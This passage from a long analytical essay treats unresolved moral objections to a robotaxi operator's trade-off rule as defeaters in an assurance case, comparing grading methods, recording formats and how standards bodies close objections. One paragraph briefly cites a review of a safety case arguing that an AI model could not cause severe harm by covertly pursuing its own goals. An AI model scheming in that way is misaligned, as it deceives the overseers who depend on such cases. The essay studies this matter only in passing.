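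Nobody could measure that 60%, because there is no agreed record of correct moral answers to check a resident's judgements against, the way a forecaster's predictions can be checked against the weather. A reviewer can still ask how people came to their views. Residents who reached the same conclusion from different experiences, such as pushing a wheelchair and driving a bus, deserve more attention than the same number who signed a circular letter. The reviewer should ask the operator the same question, since six engineers who trained together and approved the same draft are closer to one independent opinion than to six.

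## Grading the objections that stay unresolved

Some objections will probably still be unresolved when the operator has to decide whether to run its taxis. Engineers often face this situation with technical doubts, and they have several ways of measuring how much those doubts matter.

### Counting the answers

Goodenough and colleagues score a claim by the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. Cohen's name for this score is "Baconian probability", but it is not a probability in the ordinary sense. A score of 0/4 means that nobody has yet eliminated any of the four defeaters, not that the claim is certainly false.

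Suppose that each of the four blocks in Goodenough and colleagues' small program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that makes every run fail. The program is then 99.6% likely to be free of such errors before testing, and a successful test of three blocks raises this to 99.9%. The Baconian score for the four doubts, one per block, rises from 0/4 to 3/4. They prefer the Baconian score because it gives a better idea of what the test achieved.

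If the taxi operator has answered only O1, the doubt about the data, its score is 1/4. The speed cap lets it answer O2 and O3 as well, which raises the score to 3/4 and leaves only O4 open. This is a fair record of progress, but 3/4 is not three times as good as 1/4. According to Diemert, Graydon (2016) objects in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* that these scores are only ordinal, which means they give an order but don't measure the distances between scores.

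Scores from different arguments cannot even be ranked. The small program has two possible paths, and the test follows one of them. An engineer who argues path by path therefore scores 1/2, while one who argues block by block scores 3/4, although each has one doubt left. Similarly, a rival taxi company that scores 1/2 might have only a complaint about noisy doors left to answer.

The score also depends on how people count objections. If 400 residents raise O4, the operator still scores 3/4 when O4 counts as one defeater, but only 3/403 when it counts as 400. Goodenough and colleagues remove duplicates when they combine scores, which favours counting O4 once. But each resident may mean "You had no right to decide for *me*", and those are 400 different statements. Some could be false if a few residents had signed an agreement to the rule.

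The engineers give no test for when several objections count as one defeater, but a workable one is whether a single answer would eliminate them all. A fair vote might answer the objections of 390 of the residents but not those of ten who were too young to vote, which would make two defeaters. The number of objectors still matters as evidence that the operator has made a mistake, so the case should include it separately.

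Splitting objections can inflate the score, just as adding objections that nobody holds can. If the operator divided O1 into ten doubts and answered everything except O4, it would score 12/13. Goodenough and colleagues accept that a score should reflect how likely or important each defeater is, but leave the weighting to later work.

### Adding up the chances of error

Assurance 2.0 uses ordinary probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat confidence as a subjective probability, so someone who is 95% confident in a system believes that there is a 5% chance that it contains critical faults. In their longer report on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby derive a limit on the chance that a claim is false:

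*P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)*

A deductiveness doubt is that the argument leaves something out, as it would if the operator argued group by group and forgot the cyclists. An evidential doubt concerns the evidence, as O1 does. An interior doubt is that a step in the reasoning may not hold in this case. O2 is roughly a doubt of this kind about the step from a lower total to an acceptable rule.

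If the evidence is good and every step guarantees the next, the claim is true. The claim can therefore be false only if the argument has a flaw, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the chances of each possible flaw. O3 attacks the claim directly and needs no term of its own in that sum, because if O3 shows that the claim is false, the operator's argument must contain a flaw.

Bloomfield and Rushby then judge each remaining doubt by its risk, which is its likelihood multiplied by its consequences.

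| Level | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | The risk from this one doubt is above the threshold for concern | No |
| Minor | The risk is below the threshold, but many such doubts might exceed it together | Only if manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many such doubts stay below the threshold together | Yes |

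They suggest that ten minor doubts might be acceptable, but not 100. They also say that engineers who suspect a step in the reasoning is actually wrong must investigate and eliminate that doubt. By that standard, the operator could never leave O2 as a residual doubt.

### The chance that an objection is decisive

The closest moral counterpart to the likelihood of a fault is someone's credence, or degree of belief, that an objection is decisive, meaning enough by itself to make the top claim false. Suppose six objections remain open: O3, O4, the cyclists' complaint, the loss of quiet streets, the objection to pricing injuries, and the objection that nobody can compare injuries with minutes. If an assessor gives each a credence of 0.05 (an invented figure), the credences sum to 0.30.

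The assessor's credences therefore imply at most a 30% chance that at least one of the six objections is decisive. The chance is about 26% if the objections are independent and 5% if either all of them are decisive or none is. The sum is a useful warning that an operator can find every objection easy to dismiss and still have a considerable chance of being wrong. But it is only as reliable as the assessor's opinions, which nobody can check against a record of correct moral answers. A resident who gives O3 a credence of 0.5 and agrees about the rest gets a sum of 0.75.

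The sum can also be too low, because objections such as the extra risk and the loss of quiet streets may defeat the claim only in combination. An assessor who was sure that these two were decisive together, but that no objection was decisive alone, would get a sum of zero while believing the claim was false. The assessor could list the combination as a separate objection, but six objections have 57 combinations of two or more.

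The sum also doesn't measure how serious a wrong would be. An engineer would multiply each credence by the consequences. For O3, with a credence of 0.05, that would count only one-twentieth of the district's extra injury, even though the operator expects all of it whether or not the objection is decisive.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as serious. The severity field in *Defeater Cards* describes the risk to the argument, which may be small even when the harm to a person is great. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that one of its AI models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The argument did not define "severe harm", and the company had written elsewhere that society should decide what is severe. The reviewers had to adopt their own definition, which included losses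 above $1 billion and 100 to 1,000 deaths. The taxi operator would also need a threshold, and choosing one for the residents would give them another reason to raise O4.

The figure of 0.30 is the same whether the six objections come from six different groups or all from the district's wheelchair users. The engineers' levels also don't reflect how burdens are distributed, though ten minor burdens might be manageable when spread across a city and intolerable on one street. The operator could partly fix this by keeping a separate total for each group.

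People can add credences whatever they think about morality, because this is only a calculation about error. But anyone who adds the complaints themselves, as the engineers do with minor risks, takes a side in the dispute over aggregation. Someone who denies that small complaints from different people add up would not find 100 such complaints worse than ten, but could still add up one resident's complaints.

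### Grades in words

In most qualitative methods, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, propose a way to grade confidence without giving an exact number. Certus is a small programming language in which people express their confidence in words, from "zero" through "low" and "high" to "certain". Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a set that something can partly belong to. On a scale from 0 to 1, for instance, 0.7 counts fully as "high" and 0.55 only partly.

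Diemert and Weber chose verbal grades over numerical ones partly because numbers are easy to misread. A manager who hears that confidence is 0.93 may wonder why 0.92 wouldn't be enough, or wrongly conclude that the system has a 7% chance of failing.

Defeaters get grades as well. A doubt is graded "low" if it is not very credible but nobody can entirely rule it out. Users then write rules that compute a claim's grade from the grades beneath it. In an example about a car's cruise control, one rule caps the confidence that a source code inspection can support at "high", however good the inspection was.

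Keeping grades separate from rules suits moral objections better than a single credence does. The operator and the residents may agree that "this rule wrongs us" is certainly true but disagree about what follows for the top claim. In Certus, they could record that agreement as a grade and argue separately about the rule that links it to the top claim. The operator might write, "If the trade-off rule certainly wrongs a group, confidence that it is acceptable is at most medium," and the residents could then argue that "medium" is too generous. Diemert's requirements for such methods also bar any claim from receiving the highest grade until every defeater against it is resolved, so a complaint that stays true would always keep the claim it challenges below that grade.

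A badly chosen rule can still hide an objection. The built-in rule in Certus scores the grades from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", counts defeaters as negative, and takes the average. If the operator has one piece of evidence graded "certain" and O3 is graded "low", the average of 6 and −2 is 2, so confidence in the claim is "low". If the operator then commissions two more studies of the city's total and they are also graded "certain", the average rises to 4 and confidence to "high", even though O3 is still unanswered.

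Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found the same kind of masking in older methods. They examined twelve techniques and constructed examples with implausible results for nine of them. In one example, a safety argument covered 21 hazards. When they made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, the score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument as acceptable. They then redescribed 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.08. Counting the objections of 400 residents as one objection or as 400 could change a score just as arbitrarily.

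With another technique, they cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. If an ethical case were scored this way, forgetting the cyclists would barely change the score.

Graders are not very consistent either. In an experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students assessed the same arguments more than once on a five-point scale, and their repeated ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. There is little reason to expect more consistent grades for moral objections, especially from people with something to gain.

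Certus is newer than the techniques Graydon and Holloway tested, so their findings don't show that it is unreliable. Diemert and Weber said in 2025 that Certus still needed studies to show that its results could be trusted. The 19 practitioners Diemert interviewed about assurance cases were generally critical of quantitative methods and preferred reviews, checklists and defeaters.

Grading may be most useful for the discussion it prompts. Two of the reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument tried weighing its evidence formally. They found the outputs "not directly useful", but they valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from several angles. If the operator grades O3 "low" and a resident grades it "very high", the difference at least gives them something specific to discuss.

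### Objections that may never stay residual

A city could also require that certain objections be resolved before the taxis start running, whatever grade they receive. The closest equivalent in engineering is what Diemert calls the strict interpretation of defeaters, under which any unresolved defeater defeats the claim, however little anyone believes the defeater. Diemert thinks some practitioners might favour this where a failure could be catastrophic, and allows different interpretations in different parts of the same case. The operator could therefore treat a short list of objections strictly and grade the rest. The PRAISE rule against letting any group bear only risk already works much like an entry on such a list. The engineers do not discuss a general rule of this kind for moral objections, so the arguments for and against it have to be inferred.

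One advantage of the rule is that favourable evidence on other points cannot offset a listed objection. If O3 is on the list, more studies of the city's total will not help the operator. The rule is also harder to manipulate. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can use quantitative measures to create an illusion of rigour, and an operator could easily lower its credence in O3 from 0.05 to 0.01, but it would find it much harder to deny that injuries in the district will rise and that the residents cannot use the taxis. The rule also encourages better designs. An operator that may file O3 as a minor doubt has little reason to accept slower trips. Under the rule, it must introduce the speed cap, leave the district, or show that O3 is false.

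A strict rule gives a baseless objection as much power as a good one. Somebody could stop the service by alleging, without evidence, that the taxis aim at cyclists. The list therefore needs a minimum standard of credibility, so someone still has to grade the objections. It also needs a threshold for harm, or it would stop almost every road scheme. With that threshold, a tiny difference in a forecast could decide whether the service runs.

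Listed objections can also block every option. Suppose the list protects anyone who will suffer a serious injury that the operator could have prevented. The person injured in the district could then object to running the taxis, and the nine people who would otherwise be injured elsewhere could object to withdrawing them. The speed cap solves this problem here, but other cities may have no such remedy. The list could avoid the deadlock by covering only harms that the operator causes. But a utilitarian would reject the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it, so the list would be open to moral objection.

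These problems are smaller if the list is short, the council or a regulator writes it before seeing the forecast, and every entry has a remedy that is usually available. O3 meets the last condition here only because the cap is cheap. O4 is a better candidate because in most cities the operator can ask a body with the right to decide.

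## Recording unresolved objections

If the taxis start running while an objection is unresolved, somebody should record the objection and why the taxis went into service anyway. Otherwise, someone who later reviews the assurance case may find a supported top claim and no sign that anyone objected. Engineers already have several ways to record doubts, but they designed them for technical ones.

### Crosses and dashed arrows

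Many engineers draw their assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains. Symbols called goals contain claims, others called solutions refer to evidence, and arrows show what supports what. Version 3, set out in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), also lets engineers draw challenges. A dashed arrow runs from the objection to the part of the argument it challenges, and a cross marks whatever a challenge has defeated. The objection can be a claim with its own supporting argument or a piece of evidence. The software guide *Dialectic Extension* calls these counter goals and counter solutions. SCSC's slides on the new version, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), connect the addition with the criticism of bias in safety cases made by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the Nimrod disaster.

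An engineer would show that the operator had eliminated O3 by putting a cross through it. To show that the operator had overruled O3, the engineer could leave it unmarked and cross out the dashed arrow between O3 and the top claim. The diagram would then contain a complaint that still stands but does not defeat the claim. SCSC does not propose this use, but its rules allow a cross on an arrow as well as on a claim. However, the diagram would look the same if O3 were irrelevant to the claim, such as a complaint about the colour of the taxis. GSN defines only one status for a challenge, "defeated", and has no symbol for the person who made the decision.

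The terms "rebut" and "undercut" can also mislead. In SCSC's guidance on challenges, a challenge "rebuts" if it is a claim with its own argument and "undercuts" if it is a piece of evidence, whichever part of the case it attacks. Another chapter of the same standard uses the terms differently, an inconsistency SCSC promises to fix. Anyone who copies a defeater's type from a GSN diagram should therefore check what the label meant in that diagram.

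SCSC leaves experts to judge how far a defeat spreads through the argument. If a claim rests on the product's design, its development process and experience in the field, experts may decide that the claim survives the loss of one of these. They should record their reasons in the accompanying text. A challenge that remains in a finished diagram may be a residual doubt that the engineers accepted, or one that they answered. SCSC also suggests ways to keep the final diagram tidy, such as moving the challenges to a separate layer or an earlier version. That makes sense for a diagram with hundreds of boxes, but residents who look up the published case might not find their objection in it.

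### Residual doubts and the sentencing statement

The logic of Assurance 2.0 treats "addressed" defeaters and accepted residual doubts the same way, so only whatever explanation the engineers attach can show whether an objection was eliminated or overruled. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that accepting a doubt should be a conscious decision recorded in the case, but they do not require anyone to record who will suffer if the doubt is justified.

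Assessors could record unresolved objections in the "sentencing statement" they write after reviewing a case, which explains their decision about deployment. Under the suggested headings, assessors confirm that they understand the system and have actively explored doubts, identified evidence that could prove them wrong and considered their own biases. An assessor could honestly complete all of these without mentioning the district. An additional heading, such as "I have overruled the following objections", would be easy to include, and the people who approve the taxis are likely to read the statement.

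### Defeater Cards

*Defeater Cards*, a June 2026 paper by software engineers at Iowa State University, offers a fuller form. They drew on 46 papers about assurance cases and related kinds of documentation, as well as their own experience, to derive 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, such as where it came from, why somebody dismissed it and what risk remains after a fix. The card has six headings: what, why, who, when, where and how. It also has a status field, with "open", "mitigated" and "residual" as examples.

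They tried the card on two systems. The first was a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and must detect and avoid other aircraft. When its sensors disagreed, as in glare near the horizon, the drone could alternate between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The original argument relied on the assumption that several sensors would be more reliable than one, but the card records that poorly calibrated sensors could reinforce each other's errors. The status stays "open" because the proposed fix, which keeps the camera from pointing too near the sun, is not available on every aircraft. The second system was a molecular program, a set of DNA strands that react in a particular order. Changes in concentration had upset the timing. The researchers adjusted the strands and marked the defeater "mitigated", but noted that the reactions were still sensitive to temperature.

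The cards record technical problems well, and several of their fields would also work for moral objections. They are meant to preserve the exchange of challenges and replies, because rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones. They also have room for disagreements between reviewers.

The "who" heading is the weakest part for this purpose. It covers the people and software that found or reviewed the defeater, and lists people's professional expertise instead of their names to protect privacy. A resident who raises O3 may have no relevant profession, and matters to the case because a taxi might hit them. The card has no field for the people who could be harmed. It also has no status for a true objection that the operator has decided to override. "Residual" comes closest, but it would put the district's complaint in the same category as the molecular program's sensitivity to temperature.

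The authors have not yet studied how other people use the cards. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer leaves out or misclassifies defeaters to make a case look stronger. A form cannot prevent this by itself, so they suggest measures such as third-party assessment. The choice of third party matters even more when the objection is moral.

### How standards bodies close an objection

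Standards bodies regularly have to make decisions that some participants still oppose. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, does so without voting. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes the principles behind its method, though not as binding rules. A working group tries to satisfy everyone but needs only "rough consensus", which means it has addressed all objections but not necessarily accommodated them all.

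Suppose somebody objects that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. The others agree, but they have used something like X for years and think an untested protocol would be riskier. If the chair finds that the group has properly considered the objection, work on X can continue. The group has overruled the objection but not resolved it, because X is still clumsier. The objector should get a reasoned explanation and may appeal.

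Consensus does not depend on how many people are on each side. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred participants support a protocol, a few warn that it will congest the network, and nobody answers them. The group has not reached consensus, because it may dismiss an objection but not ignore it. If the minority gives up and says "Forget it, do what you want", there is still no consensus, because the objection is still unanswered.

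Resnick also considers the opposite problem, in which a participant recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to repeat an objection that has already been answered. If the chair asks each of them for further information and nobody replies, the chair may proceed.

The operator could deal with many frivolous objections in much the same way, by opening one record per objection instead of one per letter and asking new objectors what they would add. But unlike a salesperson who knows nothing about the protocol and has little to contribute to a technical decision, a resident with no new argument may still bear the risk. The record should therefore still count the affected people who share the objection.

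The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition meets that description. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but they do not have to succeed, because it is not a veto. They note any other opposition in the minutes and carry on. Opponents can appeal. These rules come from recent editions of the ISO/IEC Directives. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, announced a new one in May 2026.

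The ISO rule would give the district's 200 wheelchair users little protection if the leaders judged importance by headcount. The wheelchair users are 0.4% of the district's population and a much smaller share of the city's, but they may bear all of the extra risk.

### Published objections and private names

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has the most explicit procedure of the three. W3C says that when somebody files a formal objection, its staff first look for a solution that everyone can accept. If they find none, a Council can overrule the objection, so that the original decision stands, or sustain it, so that the decision lapses. Either way, the Council writes a report explaining why.

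The Council took over a role that had belonged to the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee. W3C (2023) considered appointing a technical director instead, but noted that formal objections are "rarely only technical". Another option was a small paid directorate, but it would have needed funding that kept it independent. An assessor paid by the taxi operator would raise the same problem of independence.

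Even a technical dispute can end with an objection unresolved. W3C (2026) reports an objection to a standard for digital credentials because it refers readers to a paywalled ISO standard for mobile driving licences. The staff weighed several factors and judged it best to keep the reference. This overruled the objection without resolving it, because the ISO standard still isn't free.

W3C also uses different words for different outcomes. Its public list of cases shows that the Council "overruled" the remaining objection to its Ethical Web Principles. A mailing-list entry records that an objection to its Privacy Principles "was resolved by consensus". That objector had complained of overly broad language and too little attention to how websites earn money. Readers can tell from the phrase "by consensus" that the Council did not simply override the objection, although agreement does not prove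 that anyone refuted it.

Another mailing-list entry quotes an objection to W3C's vision for the web, which the Council unanimously overruled, with the objector's name replaced by "Member". The operator could also withhold residents' names to protect them from retaliation, because a reviewer needs to know what the objection is and whom the rule affects, but seldom who raised it. One resident stopped objecting to the taxis because the landlord had a contract to park the fleet. Someone in that position might speak up if an independent body kept the names.

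In a small group, leaving out an objector's name may not hide their identity. If only one wheelchair user lives on a particular street, a detailed account of crossing it would identify that person. The record should then use a less specific version that the objector has approved. W3C sometimes withholds whole comments from the public. Its template for a *Supplemental Member-only Council Report* covers comments that the Council considered but only members may read. Withholding comments protects people who would otherwise stay silent, but it prevents outsiders from checking all the reasons for the decision.

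W3C members can challenge decisions through an appeal vote. According to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*, the 2025 rules raised the threshold for votes with low turnout, so that a handful of people could not overturn a major decision. W3C (2025) also added an earlier discussion stage for new working groups' charters, partly to fix small problems before they become formal objections. The operator could similarly invite comments before it settles on a trade-off rule, when changes are easier to make.

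### Dissenting judges and nuclear engineers

Courts face the same problem when judges disagree. In the US Supreme Court the majority decides, but judges in the minority can publish their reasons in a dissent alongside the judgment. The dissent does not change the outcome for the parties, but it may persuade a later court. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), John Marshall Harlan was the only judge to reject a law that segregated railway carriages by race. The Court did not declare segregated public schools unconstitutional until *Brown v. Board of Education*, 58 years later.

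Dissents sometimes lead to change sooner. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Lilly Ledbetter, who had earned less than men in similar jobs at a Goodyear tyre factory, had filed her pay claim too late. Ruth Bader Ginsburg called on Congress to act in her dissent, and Congress changed the law in 2009. The change helped other workers, but Ledbetter never received the money she had sued for.

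Her case illustrates the serious criticism that keeping a record can take the place of a remedy. An operator might document O3 in detail, publish it, and feel that it has done its duty to the residents while the injuries continue. The record should therefore list the duties to the residents that the top claim depends on.

The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment without published dissents. One common justification is that governments then cannot punish individual judges for their votes. US federal judges can dissent publicly with less risk because they normally keep their posts for life. Residents who depend on a landlord or an employer may, like the European judges, face retaliation, which is another reason to make names optional.

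Staff and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who think the agency has made a mistake can file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel reviews it, usually with one member chosen from names the objector proposes. A senior manager then decides, and the objector can appeal to a more senior official. The agency forbids retaliation and can publish the file at the end if the objector wants it to.

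In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure to argue that the plant should close until its owner could show that it would withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency disagreed and rejected his appeal in 2014. Peck received a hearing and a written answer, but the agency whose judgement he had criticised made the final decision. People who live near the plant cannot use the procedure. Like the agency, the taxi operator could let objectors propose a panel member, provided the panel did not report to the operator.

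| Body | Who decides | What it publishes | What can reopen the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | The chair of the working group | Mailing-list discussion | An appeal or a new argument |
| ISO | The leaders of the committee | Usually minutes for members only | An appeal |
| W3C | The Council | The objection and a reasoned report | An appeal vote by members |
| US Supreme Court | A majority of the judges | The judgment and any dissents, with names | A later case or a new law |
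| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A senior manager, after a panel's review | The file, if the objector agrees | An appeal to a more senior official |

### Eight fields for a moral objection

All five bodies have a way of closing an objection without pretending that the objector has agreed. None of these procedures requires anybody to state what the losing side is still owed, so that part of the record has to come from the arguments about outweighed claims. No published template seems to combine the two. A record for moral objections could have these fields:

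1. The objection, in words that the people who hold it accept. An operator that paraphrases O3 as "concerns about local traffic" has already weakened it.
2. Its target and type. The people who object should be able to check these as well.
3. The response, and whether it eliminated or overruled the objection. W3C's separate outcomes show that an organisation can publish this distinction.
4. The ranking of values behind the response, and who adopted it. If the response depends on no ranking, the entry is "none".
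5. Who bears the cost, as a group and with figures where possible.
6. What the operator owes them, with a deadline for anything it can pay or do.
7. What would reopen the case. *Defeater Cards* recommends such triggers for technical doubts that remain unresolved or may change.
8. Where the top claim discloses the objection, so that nobody can quote the claim without it.

Completing all eight takes time, and an organised campaign could use up a great deal of it. The operator can reasonably ask each objector to say who is affected and what is wrong with the rule. *Defeater Cards* asks for a rationale grounded in scientific evidence or in regulatory or ethical benchmarks, partly to prevent frivolous challenges. That would be too strict here, because some moral objections are complaints about the benchmarks. Somebody other than the operator should decide which objections are frivolous and keep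 a short list of those rejected, with a one-line explanation for each. If 50 people send in the same rejected complaint, the list needs only one line for all of them.

### The record for O4

The two records below use further invented details. The operator chose its trade-off rule on its own and ran the taxis for six months. The city council then examined the forecast and the speed cap at public meetings, and voted to keep the rule without the cap. The operator now makes claim (d), that the rule is right, all things considered, and a second claim, that it is entitled to apply the rule. It needs the second claim because O4 has no bearing on the trade-off itself.

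| Field | Entry for O4 |
|---|---|
| Objection | "You decided how much danger we should live with, and you never asked us." |
| Target and type | The claim that the operator is entitled to apply the rule; rebutting |
| Response and outcome | First six months: no refutation, but the taxis kept running, so overruled. Since the vote: eliminated, because the council now decides |
| Ranking of values | None |
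| Who bears the cost | The district's 50,000 residents, who had no say for six months |
| What the operator owes | A public apology within a month, and no change to the rule without a council vote |
| What would reopen the case | The operator changes the rule alone, a court finds that the council had no power to decide, or the operator turns out to have withheld information from the council |
| Disclosure in the claim | "The operator has been entitled to apply this rule since the council's vote, and was not entitled to before it." |

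The outcome has two parts because a later vote cannot give the residents a say in what has already happened. A single mark such as "addressed" would leave out the first six months. An apology is more convincing here than it would be for O3 because the operator has stopped doing what it is apologising for.

Some residents may reply that the council had no right to impose the risk either. That is a different objection and needs its own record. The council should not judge it, for the same reason that the operator should not judge O4.

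### The record for O3 without the speed cap

| Field | Entry for O3 |
|---|---|
| Objection | "We get the extra injuries from taxis we can't use. Whatever good they do elsewhere, you are still doing it to us." |
| Target and type | The claim that the rule is right, all things considered; rebutting, as a pro tanto reason |
| Response and outcome | The complaint is true, but the council gave more weight to the three minutes that the cap would add to each trip; overruled |
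| Ranking of values | Shorter trips above fairness and total safety in this case; adopted by the council in a public vote |
| Who bears the cost | People in the district, where serious injuries rise from 2 to 3 a year; possibly its 200 wheelchair users above all |
| What the operator owes | An explanation that gives the delay as the reason, full compensation within six months for anyone the taxis seriously injure there, and a yearly search for a better rule |
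| What would reopen the case | The delay falls to one minute, injuries exceed the forecast, new data show that wheelchair users bear most of the risk, the council changes its ranking, or O4 reopens |
| Disclosure in the claim | "The rule is right, all things considered, although it wrongs people in the district, provided that the operator does what it owes them under O3." |

This record would not work with claim (b), that nobody could reasonably reject the decision. If O3 is a reasonable ground for rejecting the decision, the claim is false regardless of any ranking by the council. The operator would have to introduce the cap, or weaken the claim and openly acknowledge the change.

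O3 also depends on O4. If a court found that the council had no power to decide, nobody with authority would have adopted the ranking that overruled O3, and both cases would reopen. The operator should therefore settle O4 first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly notes that the order in which engineers tackle technical defeaters can greatly affect the time and effort required.

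The company's marketing department will probably dislike the sentence in the last row and may want to print only its first seven words, which would leave out the condition on which the claim depends. If a taxi seriously injures someone in the district and the operator does not pay within six months, the condition fails, and the operator can no longer say that its trade-off rule is acceptable.
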